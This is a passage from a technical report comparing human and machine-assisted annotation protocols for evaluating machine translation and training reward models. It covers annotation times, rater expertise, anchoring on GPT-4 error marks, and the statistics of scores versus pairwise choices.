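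| What differs | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESA or MQM, German experiment (medians) | 29 s | 38 s | 1.3 |
| Median or mean, German ESA | 29 s | 58 s | 2.0 |
| German or Japanese ESA (means) | 58 s | 151 s | 2.6 |
| German or in-house Russian ESA, short segments (medians) | 29 s | 108 s | 3.7 |

The mean of 58 seconds comes from *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. Its ESA raters marked the same number of errors and gave the same average score as the first ESA group in the German experiment, so the figures almost certainly describe the same work. The choice of average can therefore change how long a protocol appears to take more than dropping MQM's error categories does.

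The Russian figure in the table covers only social media posts, which were about as long as the German segments (18 words on average). Across all types of text, the Russian median was 148 seconds, or 5.1 times the German one. The Japanese segments ranged from 10 to 120 words, so some of the gap between German and Japanese probably comes from length. Language, translation quality and software also differed.

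Contrastive ESA times also differed twofold between campaigns, and the raters who tested Pearmut took over two minutes per item with ordinary ESA. The German times look unusually short, so a budget based on them could be several times too low.

### Crowdworkers and professional translators

Freitag and colleagues compared raters under more controlled conditions in 2021. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored the same WMT 2020 translations on the same 0-to-6 scale, without marking errors. A separate group of professionals annotated the same translations with MQM. Each language pair had ten sets of translations, which gives 45 pairs of sets to put in order.

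| | Gap between highest and lowest average | Pairs in the same order as MQM |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, crowd | 0.46 points | 41 of 45 |
| English–German, professionals | 1.84 points | 44 of 45 |
| Chinese–English, crowd | 0.28 points | 27 of 45 |
| Chinese–English, professionals | 0.45 points | 44 of 45 (one tie) |

Crowdworkers gave nearly every set of translations an average rating close to 5. For Chinese–English, they rated a machine system called THUNLP highest, although its accuracy penalty was 62% higher than that of the better human translation. Professionals ranked both human translations above every machine system. Seventy crowdworkers rated Chinese–English, so one unusual rater can't explain the result.

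The comparison still favours the professionals somewhat. They gave three ratings per segment while the crowd gave only one, so random error affected the crowd's averages more. Professionals also produced the MQM scores used as the standard.

The crowd did much better on German than its poor reputation suggests, and the raters' professions do not explain the differences very well. The original WMT raters for English–German were researchers and translators, yet their scores matched the MQM order in only 29 of the 45 pairs. Many of their ratings failed quality control, and they rated different documents for different systems. A well-organised crowd can apparently outperform better-qualified raters in a campaign with these problems, at least for ranking systems.

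Professional scores were also much less reliable for single segments, the level at which reward models are trained. Their segment-level Kendall correlation with the MQM scores was only about 0.5, even though the system rankings were nearly identical.

Even trained MQM raters differ in how strictly they judge accuracy. In Freitag and colleagues' study, six professionals worked on similar amounts of text from every system. Their average accuracy penalties ranged from 0.82 to 1.55 points in English–German and from 2.51 to 4.57 in Chinese–English. If one rater scored all of a system's outputs, the system's accuracy penalty could be almost twice what another rater would give it. The researchers avoided this by having each rater judge all ten translations of a document.

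*GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) gives further evidence that trained raters disagree. It reports agreement between two raters as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa was 0.21 and 0.23 for segments in two sets of WMT English–German annotations. The paper's own annotations, which went through two rounds, had kappas of 0.26 to 0.54, depending on the language pair. The second round may have raised agreement, but the texts and languages also differed, and a second round adds paid time.

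### Non-experts and pairwise choices

Freitag and colleagues cite earlier research in which crowdworkers were more tolerant of subtle translation errors than professionals were. When raters giving preference labels miss an error, they choose between the translations based on what they did notice, which is often how well the text reads.

Taking a majority vote makes labels less accurate when more than half of raters miss the same kind of mistake. Suppose one translation is faithful but clumsy, and the other is fluent but wrong. Raters choose the faithful one if they notice the mistake and the fluent one if they don't. To use invented rates, if professionals miss the mistake 20% of the time and non-experts miss it 70% of the time, a majority vote of three independent raters would reduce wrong labels to about 10% for professionals but increase them to about 78% for non-experts.

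The closest evidence on real crowdworkers comes from Hosking and colleagues, whose raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They rated answers one at a time, so the result suggests that raters choosing between two answers might also miss these errors, but the study didn't test this. Seeing two outputs together could make mistakes easier to spot, as it seemed to in Song and colleagues' Chinese–English experiment, but those raters were professional translators.

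A more direct test would give both groups pairs in which the less fluent translation is the faithful one, and record which translation each rater chose and which errors they noticed. Without such pairs, agreement with professionals could be high only because the better translation was usually also more fluent.

### Where non-experts are good enough

Among the translation protocols that mark errors, the case for using raters without professional training is strongest for ESA. In the German study, raters with no MQM training ranked systems as well as MQM professionals did. The in-house Russian raters marked nearly as many major errors as the experts did. But a "non-expert" here still knows both languages well, and the WMT raters' results suggest that bilingual skill alone does not guarantee thorough error marking.

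Raters need more expertise for MQM and RATE, because they have to tell a mistranslation from an awkward phrase and assign each error to the right category. A developer could use these methods on only a sample of the ESA annotations, to estimate how many of the marked errors concern meaning and how many serious errors the cheaper raters missed.

For P.835, almost any listener can rate the noise, but someone checking the words has to understand the language. Almost anyone can make pairwise choices in practice, since there are no categories to learn, but that doesn't mean they can detect an unfaithful output.

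Whatever the protocol, a project can test candidates on the skill it needs before hiring them. A test of fidelity should mix correct translations with fluent ones that get a number wrong, omit a condition or reverse a negation. Without the correct ones, a candidate could pass by marking everything as an error.

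## Machine-marked errors and selective human annotation

To find more errors without hiring better raters, a project can have a language model mark likely errors first and ask people to correct the marks. In *Tagged Span Annotation for Detecting Translation Errors in Reasoning LLMs*, Yeom, Ryu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model mark errors in 39,684 translated segments and estimated the cost at about $139, or 0.35 cents per segment. A rater paid $30 an hour earns that in less than half a second, so machine marks save money if they reduce human work by even one second per segment.

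### Correcting machine marks under ESA

*AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, by Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, tested this approach with ESA. A tool called GEMBA prompted GPT-4 to list the errors in each translation, and the interface highlighted them as minor or major. The rater could delete marks, change their severity or add new ones. The rater then set the 0–100 score without a machine suggestion. GEMBA tends to mark too many errors rather than too few, which suits this purpose because deleting a false mark is quicker than searching a whole translation for a missed error.

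The researchers hired 21 professional translators, all native German speakers, and used the same English–German translations as the earlier comparison of ESA and MQM. Different people did the assisted and unassisted work.

| | ESA | ESA with machine marks | Machine marks alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
| Share of errors marked major | 37% | 46% | 45% |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 | – |
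| Time per segment | 58 s | 52 s | – |
| Reported time per marked error | 71 s | 31 s | – |

Budgets should be based on the time per segment, because raters are also paid to check segments without errors. The time per segment fell by only 10%, which at $30 an hour lowers the cost from 48 to 43 cents per segment. The time per marked error fell much further because there were 3.6 times as many marks, most of them supplied by GPT-4.

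The 71 seconds per error is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. Dividing 58 seconds per segment by 0.45 errors per segment gives 129 seconds per error, while the same calculation for assisted ESA gives 32, close to the reported 31. The researchers may have averaged the unassisted times differently, but they don't explain how. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* appeared at NAACL in April 2025, and the final version still reports 58 seconds per segment and 71 per error without assistance, and 52 and 31 with it.

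The time per error matters to a developer who wants the error marks themselves, if the extra marks are correct. Some probably are, since the original WMT raters marked far more errors in these translations than the unassisted ESA raters did.

More practice might increase the saving a little, because raters sped up mostly during the first 15% of their segments and the assisted raters each had fewer segments to practise on. Raters also spent time moving marks by a few characters, each time deleting the old mark and drawing a new one. The researchers suggest telling raters to leave marks that are roughly in the right place. That makes sense if only the score matters, but it would produce less precise labels for training a model to locate errors.

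### Skipping segments without machine marks

Skipping human annotation of some segments saves more. GPT-4 found no errors in 23.8% of segments, and raters added none to 88% of these. Giving every segment without machine marks a score of 100 changed the order of only one of the 78 pairs of systems. Dropping source segments for which GPT-4 found no errors in most systems' translations had the same result.

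The estimated saving is up to 24% of the budget. Combined with the faster marking, this would reduce the average human time from 58 to about 40 seconds per segment. The real saving is probably smaller, because a segment with nothing to correct should take less time than average.

The filter works for ranking systems because, if GPT-4 misses errors about equally often in every system's translations, the averages all rise slightly and the order stays the same.

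A reward model, however, learns from individual labels. Raters added at least one error to 12% of the segments that GPT-4 had left unmarked, or 2.9% of all segments. In a dataset of 100,000 segments, the filter would label 23,800 as perfect, about 2,900 of them wrongly.

Those wrong labels would also be systematic, because they all involve errors that GPT-4 misses. If it tends to miss fluent mistranslations, the reward model would learn to accept them, and more data from the same filter would only reinforce this. The 12% may also be an underestimate, since raters could search less carefully when a translation has no marks.

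A project could estimate how many errors the filter misses by sending a random tenth of the skipped segments to annotators who don't know that the machine found no errors in them. This would reduce the saving from 23.8% to 21.4%.

### MQM re-annotation

Riley and colleagues tested a similar procedure, MQM re-annotation, in which a rater receives a completed set of marks and can delete, change or add to them. The first marks came from the same rater, another rater, or an automatic system, either GEMBA or a version of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro trained on earlier MQM data. Raters did not know where the marks came from.

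The table gives the results for Chinese–English first and English–German second. All figures are percentages of the number of marks the rater received.

| Source of the first marks | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted | New errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rater | 81.3 / 83.4 | 7.8 / 6.4 | 10.9 / 10.2 | 30.1 / 41.0 |
| Another rater | 61.9 / 67.3 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 25.3 / 20.9 | 59.2 / 54.6 |
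| Machine | 48.0 / 47.5 | 23.3 / 27.6 | 28.7 / 24.9 | 173.8 / 202.1 |

A second pass mostly finds errors that the first one missed. Even raters reviewing their own work added three to four new errors for every ten they had marked, and deleted only one. Agreement on which translation is better also rose, from 0.572 to as much as 0.659 in English–German and from 0.526 to 0.573 in Chinese–English. This agreement is between separate groups of raters who had not seen each other's marks, so the gain is good evidence that the labels improved. But Riley and colleagues don't report how long raters took to review human marks, so the annotation cost of the second pass is unknown.

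Starting from machine marks took 12% less time than starting from scratch in Chinese–English and 2% less in English–German. The saving was probably so small because raters still had to read the whole translation to find errors the machine had missed. The table shows that they changed or deleted about half of the machine's marks and added roughly two new errors for each mark they received.

Even these small savings may not come from the machine marks, because the raters who reviewed them had already annotated the same translations from scratch. The same problem affects the conclusion that machine marks improve quality without extra human effort. The corrected machine marks agreed better with the human-only second pass than first-pass marks did, but looking at the translation again could have caused that. A fair test would need raters who had never seen the translations.

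Both studies used WMT 2023 translations, but in one GPT-4 marked over three times as many errors as the unassisted ESA raters, while in the other the MQM raters marked 2.7 times as many as the automatic systems. The difference probably depends more on how strict the raters were than on the machines. Machine marks can add many errors to those lenient raters find, but strict raters still have to find most errors themselves. The time per segment hardly changes in either case.

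Machine assistance can save much more when the right answer is clearer. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026) reports that annotation took 24 hours with a language model's help, compared with an estimated 69 hours by hand. Human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.872, a level translation raters rarely reach, and the best model agreed with them at 0.794. A person can check such labels quickly because most are right and the wrong ones are easy to recognise.

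### Correcting the machine or following it

The main objection to machine marks is anchoring, the tendency of raters to stay close to a suggestion they have already seen. In the ESA study, machine marks raised the correlation between two raters' direct scores from 0.376 to 0.533, and the correlation between scores calculated from their error marks from 0.327 to 0.671.

The researchers attribute the second increase to the shared marks but take the first as a sign of better annotation, because people set those scores themselves. That conclusion is too strong, because both raters saw the same marks just before scoring. If GPT-4 marks a correct phrase as a major error and both raters believe it, they will both lower their scores and agree more closely on a wrong score.

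A similar problem affects the claim that assisted ESA needs fewer annotations, perhaps 2,000 instead of 2,500. The claim rests on the same small-sample test of rankings as the earlier comparison of ESA and MQM. With 40 segments, assisted scores matched the protocol's own full ranking for 92.4% of system pairs, and unassisted scores for 90.3%. But GPT-4's marks alone reached 93.1%, and because a single model can be consistently wrong, a high match rate doesn't show that the full ranking is correct.

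More direct tests of anchoring had mixed results. The attention checks again used random words, which the researchers left without machine marks. Assisted raters marked the random words 71% of the time, compared with 56% for unassisted raters, but they gave the damaged translation a lower score less often (76% against 86%). Averaged over these two criteria and a third, the number of errors marked, the pass rate was 69% for assisted raters and 65% for unassisted raters. Assisted raters evidently kept looking outside the highlighted text, although they left 29% of the random words unmarked.

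Raters accepted 84% of the machine's marks in the document just before an attention check and 73% in the document just after. The researchers see this as a sign that raters notice the machine's mistakes. It also means that raters are less likely to accept a mark when they have just seen the machine make mistakes, which adds noise to the labels. Raters edited the same amount throughout the task, so they did not become more trusting over time, but they may have been too trusting from the start.

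Riley and colleagues tested whether raters would accept false error marks. In one document per language pair, they marked random words as major errors, avoiding anything a human rater had marked. Raters left 12.8% of these false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German. The median rater kept 8.8% and 13.5%, respectively, but one rater kept 78.8%. A project could plant false marks in the same way to find the few raters who accept nearly everything. Less experienced raters may be easier to mislead than these professional MQM raters.

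Anchoring matters more when the marking model is related to one of the systems under evaluation. Both GPT-4's marks and the assisted ESA scores ranked a GPT-4 translation system first. That system may have been the best, but the researchers treat the result as a warning that the method favours systems built on the marking model. They suggest using two different models to mark errors. They advise against using assisted annotations to evaluate automatic metrics, because the labels would favour the metric that supplied the marks. A reward model trained on such labels could learn the same bias.

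One safeguard is to show the machine's marks only after the rater has made a first judgment. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes this order for labelling speakers' attributes in several languages, where the model caught some labels that people had missed. For translation, the rater would search for all the errors unaided and then review the machine's marks, which would take longer than ordinary annotation. But correcting marks from the start saves only about six seconds per segment, so a project gives up only a small saving by letting the rater go first.

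### Language models compared with human raters

If correcting machine marks saves so little time, a developer might prefer to leave people out altogether. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* compared four models with professional raters, using 70 language pairs of web text as well as WMT data. It measures agreement on marks with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a rater either misses the other's marks or adds marks the other doesn't have. The results for MQM on WMT 2023 show which errors a model can find about as well as a second person:

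| Type of mark | Two people | Gemini 2.5 Flash and a person | Each of the other three models and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping error | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Major error | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12–0.16 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.06–0.15 |

The models came close to human agreement on mistranslations, which is encouraging for collecting fidelity labels. All four did worse on omissions, three of them far worse. A reward model trained on their marks might therefore learn to penalise wrong facts but not missing ones.

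Agreement on scores varied a lot between languages. On the web texts, Gemini's MQM scores agreed with a person's significantly better than two people's agreed with each other in 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly worse in 7. However, 20 of those 25 pairs did not include English, and people agreed least on such pairs. The researchers rightly warn against concluding that a model can replace people where people barely agree. For ESA scores from WMT 2025, Gemini's agreement with a person was significantly better than a second person's in 8 of 44 combinations of language pair and domain, and worse in 20.

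The clearest failure was in Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the human raters gave them zero, as the instructions required. The models had the same instructions but gave these high scores because the translations were accurate. A developer interested only in fidelity might prefer the models' scores. Still, the case shows that a model can fail to follow part of the protocol without any indication in its output.

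The models were also poor at recognising error-free segments, which the filter depends on. In the ESA data, two people agreed on which segments were error-free with an F1 of 0.47, compared with 0.37 for Gemini and a person and only 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and a person. In the MQM data, where segments were several paragraphs long, even two people reached only 0.10 to 0.18. The filter's results come from segments averaging 18 words, so it would be risky to assume it works on long texts.

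Newer models may do better, since the strongest of the four was from 2025. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 with professional annotators on 225 translated benchmark questions in nine languages. GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.23 for Mistral-Large and 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini, but it found only 44% of the errors that the annotators had marked. The study had one annotator per language, so we can't tell how well a second person would have done. GPT-5.2's F1 also can't be compared directly with the figures in the table, because Thellmann and colleagues required marks to overlap by at least 80% of the shorter one, while the table counts an overlap of a single character.

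*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) describes accurate error detection as a persistent challenge. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found only moderate agreement between language models and skilled annotators across three tasks, although the models made errors about as often as skilled crowdworkers. Replacing crowdworkers with a model therefore sacrifices less quality than replacing professionals.

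### Training on machine marks

A training set can still be useful when agreement on individual marks is low, because some of the errors cancel out. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, tested this by training the same kind of scoring model twice, once on human MQM marks and once on marks from GPT-4o, using 20,703 Chinese–English and 10,121 English–German segments. They then compared the two models' scores with human scores on other segments.

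| Test segments | Chinese–English: trained on human marks | Chinese–English: trained on GPT-4o marks | English–German: trained on human marks | English–German: trained on GPT-4o marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.470 | 0.513 | 0.503 | 0.447 |
| Human score 0.9–1.0 | 0.019 | −0.157 | −0.041 | −0.135 |
| Human score below 0.8 | 0.434 | 0.523 | 0.692 | 0.708 |

These are Pearson correlations. Wang and colleagues write that training on GPT-4o marks gave higher Pearson correlations in both language pairs, but their results show this only for Chinese–English. By rank correlation, training on human marks gave better results overall in both pairs, clearly so in German. They trained each model only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

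For poor translations, training on GPT-4o's marks worked at least as well as training on human marks. For translations that people considered nearly perfect, the model trained on human marks could not distinguish better from worse, and the one trained on GPT-4o's marks tended to rank them in the wrong order. One reason may be that GPT-4o is stricter about small details. Before the researchers told it to grade severity on a finer scale, it marked 3.29 errors per segment, compared with 1.59 for people. For example, it marked "The battery is working" as a major error because the Chinese source says that the battery is in use.

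Near-perfect translations made up 54% of the Chinese–English test segments and 67% of the German ones, and their share will grow as systems improve. For training data, it would therefore make sense for a model to label the obviously bad outputs and for people to annotate the ones that look almost flawless. The filter that saves 24% when used to rank systems does the opposite, because it skips human annotation for translations in which the machine found no errors.

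## What statistics says about scores and pairwise choices

If people label the near-perfect outputs, developers still have to decide whether to ask for scores or choices. Scores seem to contain more information, because developers can turn them into a ranking but can't turn a ranking back into scores. However, people usually choose faster than they score, and a choice doesn't depend on how each rater uses the scale. Two raters who would score the same output 70 and 85 can still each pick the better of two outputs.

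If people chose between two outputs by silently scoring each one and comparing the scores, scores would contain all the information in choices and more, so the argument for scores would be decisive. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether people choose this way.

### Seven crowdsourcing tasks

For each task, the researchers randomly assigned 100 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to a scoring version or a choosing version. In one task, for example, workers either estimated the ages of people in photographs or picked the older person in each pair. The researchers turned the scores into choices by comparing consecutive answers and counted a tie as half an error. The table uses the figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), which revised several of the 2014 results.

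| Task | Errors, choosing | Errors, scoring | Median time, choosing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of misspelled words | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
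| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Search results and taglines have no right answer, so those rows show how often workers disagreed with each other.

Direct choices had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, so people evidently don't choose just by comparing two scores in their heads. Several of the gaps are small, though. The 2014 paper reported a 46% error rate for scored distances, but the revised rate is 20%, so the advantage of choosing on that task is much smaller than first reported.

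The times cover a whole task. The pairwise version presented the same questions in pairs, so it presumably needed about half as many answers. If so, one choice took 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as one score.

The researchers also combined the answers of five workers to estimate the true values. Choices gave a lower squared error than scores for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and distances (0.168 against 0.330), while the two were almost equal for spelling (0.358 against 0.350). The distance result is doubtful. The combined scores had a Kendall correlation of only 0.085 with the true order, which means about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. That fits the 2014 error rate but not the revised one, and combining five workers should have improved the order. The researchers may not have recalculated this result after the revision.

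### A criterion based on noise

Shah and colleagues then asked how much less noisy choices must be to beat scores. Their model uses these quantities:

- $d$ is the number of outputs, and $n$ is the number of answers, each of which is one score or one choice.
- $w_j$ is the true quality of output $j$. The qualities average zero and lie between $-B$ and $B$.
- $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the random error in a score.
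- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random error in a rater's impression of the difference between two outputs.

A score for output $j$ equals its quality $w_j$ plus random error. In a choice between outputs $j$ and $k$, the rater perceives $w_j - w_k$ plus random error and picks $j$ if the result is positive. If the errors are normally distributed, this is the Thurstone model, which is closely related to Bradley–Terry. The probability of picking $j$ is $\Phi((w_j - w_k)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error in the choice. If the difference in quality equals $\sigma$, the rater picks the better output 84% of the time.

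The researchers compare the two formats by minimax risk, the expected squared error of the best estimation method when the true qualities are as unfavourable as possible. If raters score every output equally often, or compare every pair equally often, the risk per output is

$$\text{scores: } \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{choices: between } b_\ell\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} \text{ and } b_u\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}$$

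$b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend on $B$ and $\sigma$ but not on $d$ or $n$, so the number of outputs and the number of answers cancel out of the comparison. Choices are better if $b_u\sigma^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and scores are better if $b_\ell\sigma^2 > \sigma_c^2$.

The two limits are far apart. In the 2014 paper, $b_\ell = 0.0008\kappa$ and $b_u = 5/\kappa^2$, with $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma)(1 - \Phi(2B/\sigma))$. Since $\kappa$ can't exceed one quarter, $b_u$ is at least 80 and $b_\ell$ is at most 0.0002. The criterion can therefore favour choices only if scores are at least about nine times as noisy as choices, and it can favour scores only if they have less than a seventieth of the noise. The experiments don't suggest a difference that large in either direction. The journal version, *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, infers only that $\sigma < \sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, meaning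 that a choice is less noisy than a comparison of two scores.

In *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee and Courtade later improved the lower bounds. For a particular project, Shah and colleagues' advice to measure both kinds of noise in a small pilot is more useful than the bounds.

### How much one choice reveals

A 0–100 score has 101 possible values and a pairwise choice has two, but much of the score's extra detail can be noise. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) shows that reducing a normally distributed measurement to a single yes or no lowers its Fisher information from $1/\sigma^2$ to at most $2/(\pi\sigma^2)$. Fisher information measures how precisely one observation can pin down an unknown value. Equivalently, *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (2019) gives $(\pi/2)\sigma^2/n$ as the lowest achievable error from $n$ observations.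 A project that keeps only the yes or no therefore needs at least 57% more observations for the same precision.

In the Thurstone model, a choice reaches this maximum only when the two outputs are equally good, and it gives less information about the size of the gap as the gap grows. If the gap is $2\sigma$, the rater picks the better output 98% of the time, and each choice gives about a fifth of the maximum information.

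These results lead to a simpler rule for a fixed budget of hours. Shah and colleagues did not derive it, and it applies only to close pairs with a known $\sigma$, without their worst-case guarantee. Suppose raters spend $T$ seconds on one pair, a choice takes $t_p$ seconds and a score takes $t_s$. They can make $T/t_p$ choices or give each output $T/(2t_s)$ scores. The variance of the estimated gap is

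$$\text{choices: } \frac{\pi}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\frac{t_p}{T} \qquad\qquad \text{scores: } 4\,\sigma_c^2\,\frac{t_s}{T}$$

Choosing is therefore the better use of time if

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,t_p}{\sigma_c^2\,t_s} < \frac{8}{\pi} \approx 2.55$$

If wages differ, each answer's cost replaces its time. The same adjustment changes the original criterion to $b_u\sigma^2 t_p < \sigma_c^2 t_s$ for choices and $b_\ell\sigma^2 t_p > \sigma_c^2 t_s$ for scores.

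Two invented projects show how either method can do better. Both spend one hour on a pair, enough for 72 choices or 45 scores per output. In the second project, the texts are so long that raters struggle to keep both in mind.

| | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in a score, $\sigma_c$ | 10 points | 10 points |
| Noise in a choice, $\sigma$ | 10 points | 18 points |
| Time per score | 40 s | 40 s |
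| Time per choice | 50 s | 50 s |
| Left side of the rule | 1.25 | 4.05 |
| Typical error in the gap, choosing | 1.5 points | 2.7 points |
| Typical error in the gap, scoring | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |

For the short texts, scoring would take about two hours to match one hour of choosing. For the long texts, choosing would take 1.6 hours to match one hour of scoring.

The rule also corrects the simple comparison of annotation times, in which a choice is worthwhile if it takes less than twice as long as a score. If raters choose by silently scoring both outputs, $\sigma^2$ equals $2\sigma_c^2$, and a choice must take less than 1.27 times as long as a score to be worthwhile.

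In Song and colleagues' translation experiment, a choice took about 0.8 times as long as an MQM annotation, with similar agreement on the winner. If similar agreement means $\sigma^2$ was close to $2\sigma_c^2$, the left side of the rule is about 1.6, and choosing was the better use of time for measuring overall preference between two translations.

Scoring compares better with pairwise choice when a prompt has more outputs. For $d$ outputs, the same calculation changes the limit from 2.55 to $4d/(\pi(d-1))$, which is 1.59 for five outputs and approaches 1.27 as $d$ grows. A project with a left side of 2 would therefore do better with choices for pairs and scores for sets of five.

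This assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often. Shah and colleagues show that comparing each output only with its neighbours in a list is much less efficient. For a fixed number of these choices, the total squared error grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of outputs, instead of the square.

### Private scales and biased raters

So far, the errors have been random, but raters can also use the scale differently. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) disputes the common view that only the ranking is worth keeping when they do. Suppose a lenient rater would give a good output 0.8 and a bad one 0.7, while a strict rater would give them 0.3 and 0.2. Each rates one output, assigned at random. If the lenient rater gets the good output, it scores 0.6 higher than the bad one. If the strict rater gets it, it scores 0.4 lower. The gap is larger when the better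 output has the higher score, so the size of the gap carries information that the ranking leaves out.

Wang and Shah's method therefore picks the higher-scored output with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores. They prove that it beats a coin toss for any pair of scales, as long as each rater gives better outputs higher scores. With one of their suggested formulas, though, it would be right only 52% of the time in this example. Having the same rater score both outputs works much better, because a constant leniency then cancels out. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowdsourcing tasks from their argument, because a person's scores in them may contradict that person's own ranking.

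Choices can be biased too. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares the guarantees for systems trained on ratings and on choices. Choices have the advantage when ratings are extremely biased, for instance when raters report the square of the true value (0.25 instead of 0.5). When both formats have equally strong bias and noise, choices have no provable advantage.

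Scores and choices may not measure the same quality. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate pairwise choices for answers from a language model. The two formats disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. Ties and ordinary noise explain some of this, since a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others on only 62.7% of choices. The study also found cases in which people rated the denser answer higher but chose the more accurate one in a direct comparison. The format apparently changed how much weight people gave to accuracy, which a formula based only on noise cannot capture.

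### Why more choices do not reveal fidelity

The more efficient format may still measure the wrong thing. Suppose again that a rater values an output at $aF + bP$, where $F$ is fidelity and $P$ is polish, or cleanliness for speech. The following argument is derived directly from this formula and is not a published theorem.

1. The probability that the rater picks the first output depends only on $S = a\,\Delta F + b\,\Delta P$ and the noise.
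2. With more choices, a developer can estimate that probability, and therefore $S/\sigma$, as precisely as they like.
3. Many combinations of $\Delta F$ and $\Delta P$ give the same $S$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and $S$ is 2, the first output could be 3 points more faithful and 1 point less polished, or 1 point less faithful and 3 points more polished. Both cases make every possible set of choices equally likely, so no method of analysis can tell them apart.
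4. Adding outputs doesn't help. Take any property $h$, such as length, then add $b\,h$ to the fidelity of each output and subtract $a\,h$ from its polish. Every value of $aF + bP$ stays the same, and so does the probability of every choice.

The problem is the question raters answer, so neither averaging over more raters nor using a finer scale can fix it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five labelers considered more than 25,000 pairs of responses and stated how much they would pay to get one instead of the other. Training on these amounts gave a 56% smaller squared error in the implied reward differences than training on plain choices. But a labeler who would pay $2 more for one translation could value its accuracy or its style, and the amount doesn't show which.

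Letting raters say they can't decide gives only partial information. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) analyses comparisons with four possible answers, including one for outputs that are not comparable. In its model, that answer depends on how strongly the objectives disagree, but not on which output is better on which objective. The guarantees for recovering the objectives weaken as the number of objectives grows, and they no longer guarantee anything when there are more than three.

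### Assumptions that would recover the parts

A developer can separate the two qualities by having raters or reliable metrics measure $F$ and $P$ for a sample of outputs. Regressing the choices on $\Delta F$ and $\Delta P$ then gives the weights $a$ and $b$, relative to the noise in the choices. For example, Naderi and Cutler could fit weights for speech and noise only because listeners had scored both separately.

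The two differences must also not be too strongly correlated. If the difference in polish were always the same multiple of the difference in faithfulness, the regression could recover only a combination of the weights. With a correlation of 0.9, an ordinary linear regression needs about five times as many observations to estimate each weight as precisely as it would with no correlation. *One for All* (2022) similarly warns that, in a model of preferences over items with known features, some sets of items make the hidden parameters impossible to identify from any number of comparisons.

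To find the difference in fidelity within a new pair, a developer who knows the weights must still measure the difference in polish and subtract its effect from $S$. Any error in that measurement becomes an error in fidelity. The developer can instead build pairs with equal polish, for example by changing one number in a fluent translation. A choice between them then depends only on fidelity, but such pairs cover only the kinds of errors that someone thought to insert.

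All of this assumes that raters combine the two qualities in a stable way. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that people torn between strongly held priorities may answer a forced choice arbitrarily. They also prove that comparisons of individual cases can't identify some priorities at all, such as fairness between groups, because these depend on many decisions at once. They propose asking people about their priorities directly.

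### The cost of learning which output is more faithful

If a project needs fidelity labels, the price per overall choice is misleading, because its budget should buy correct judgments about fidelity. If the differences in fidelity and polish between two outputs are independent, normally distributed, equally variable and equally important to raters, the output with the higher overall quality is the more faithful one in only 75% of pairs. Without other information, even an unlimited number of overall choices cannot identify the more faithful output more often than that.

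The limit rises to 83% if the correlation between the differences is 0.5 and falls to 67% if it is −0.5, which could happen among strong systems if the more polished ones tend to be less faithful.

Asking raters only "which output is more faithful?" avoids this limit, because polish should then have no weight in their choice. Suppose a choice on faithfulness costs $0.60 and is right 80% of the time, while an overall choice costs $0.50. A majority vote of three independent raters on faithfulness would be right about 90% of the time and cost $1.80. If faithfulness and polish are independent, spending $18 per pair on overall choices would still identify the more faithful output just 75% of the time.

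The results from Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters may not be able to ignore polish completely. But even if polish kept 30% as much weight as fidelity, the limit would be 91% under the same assumptions.

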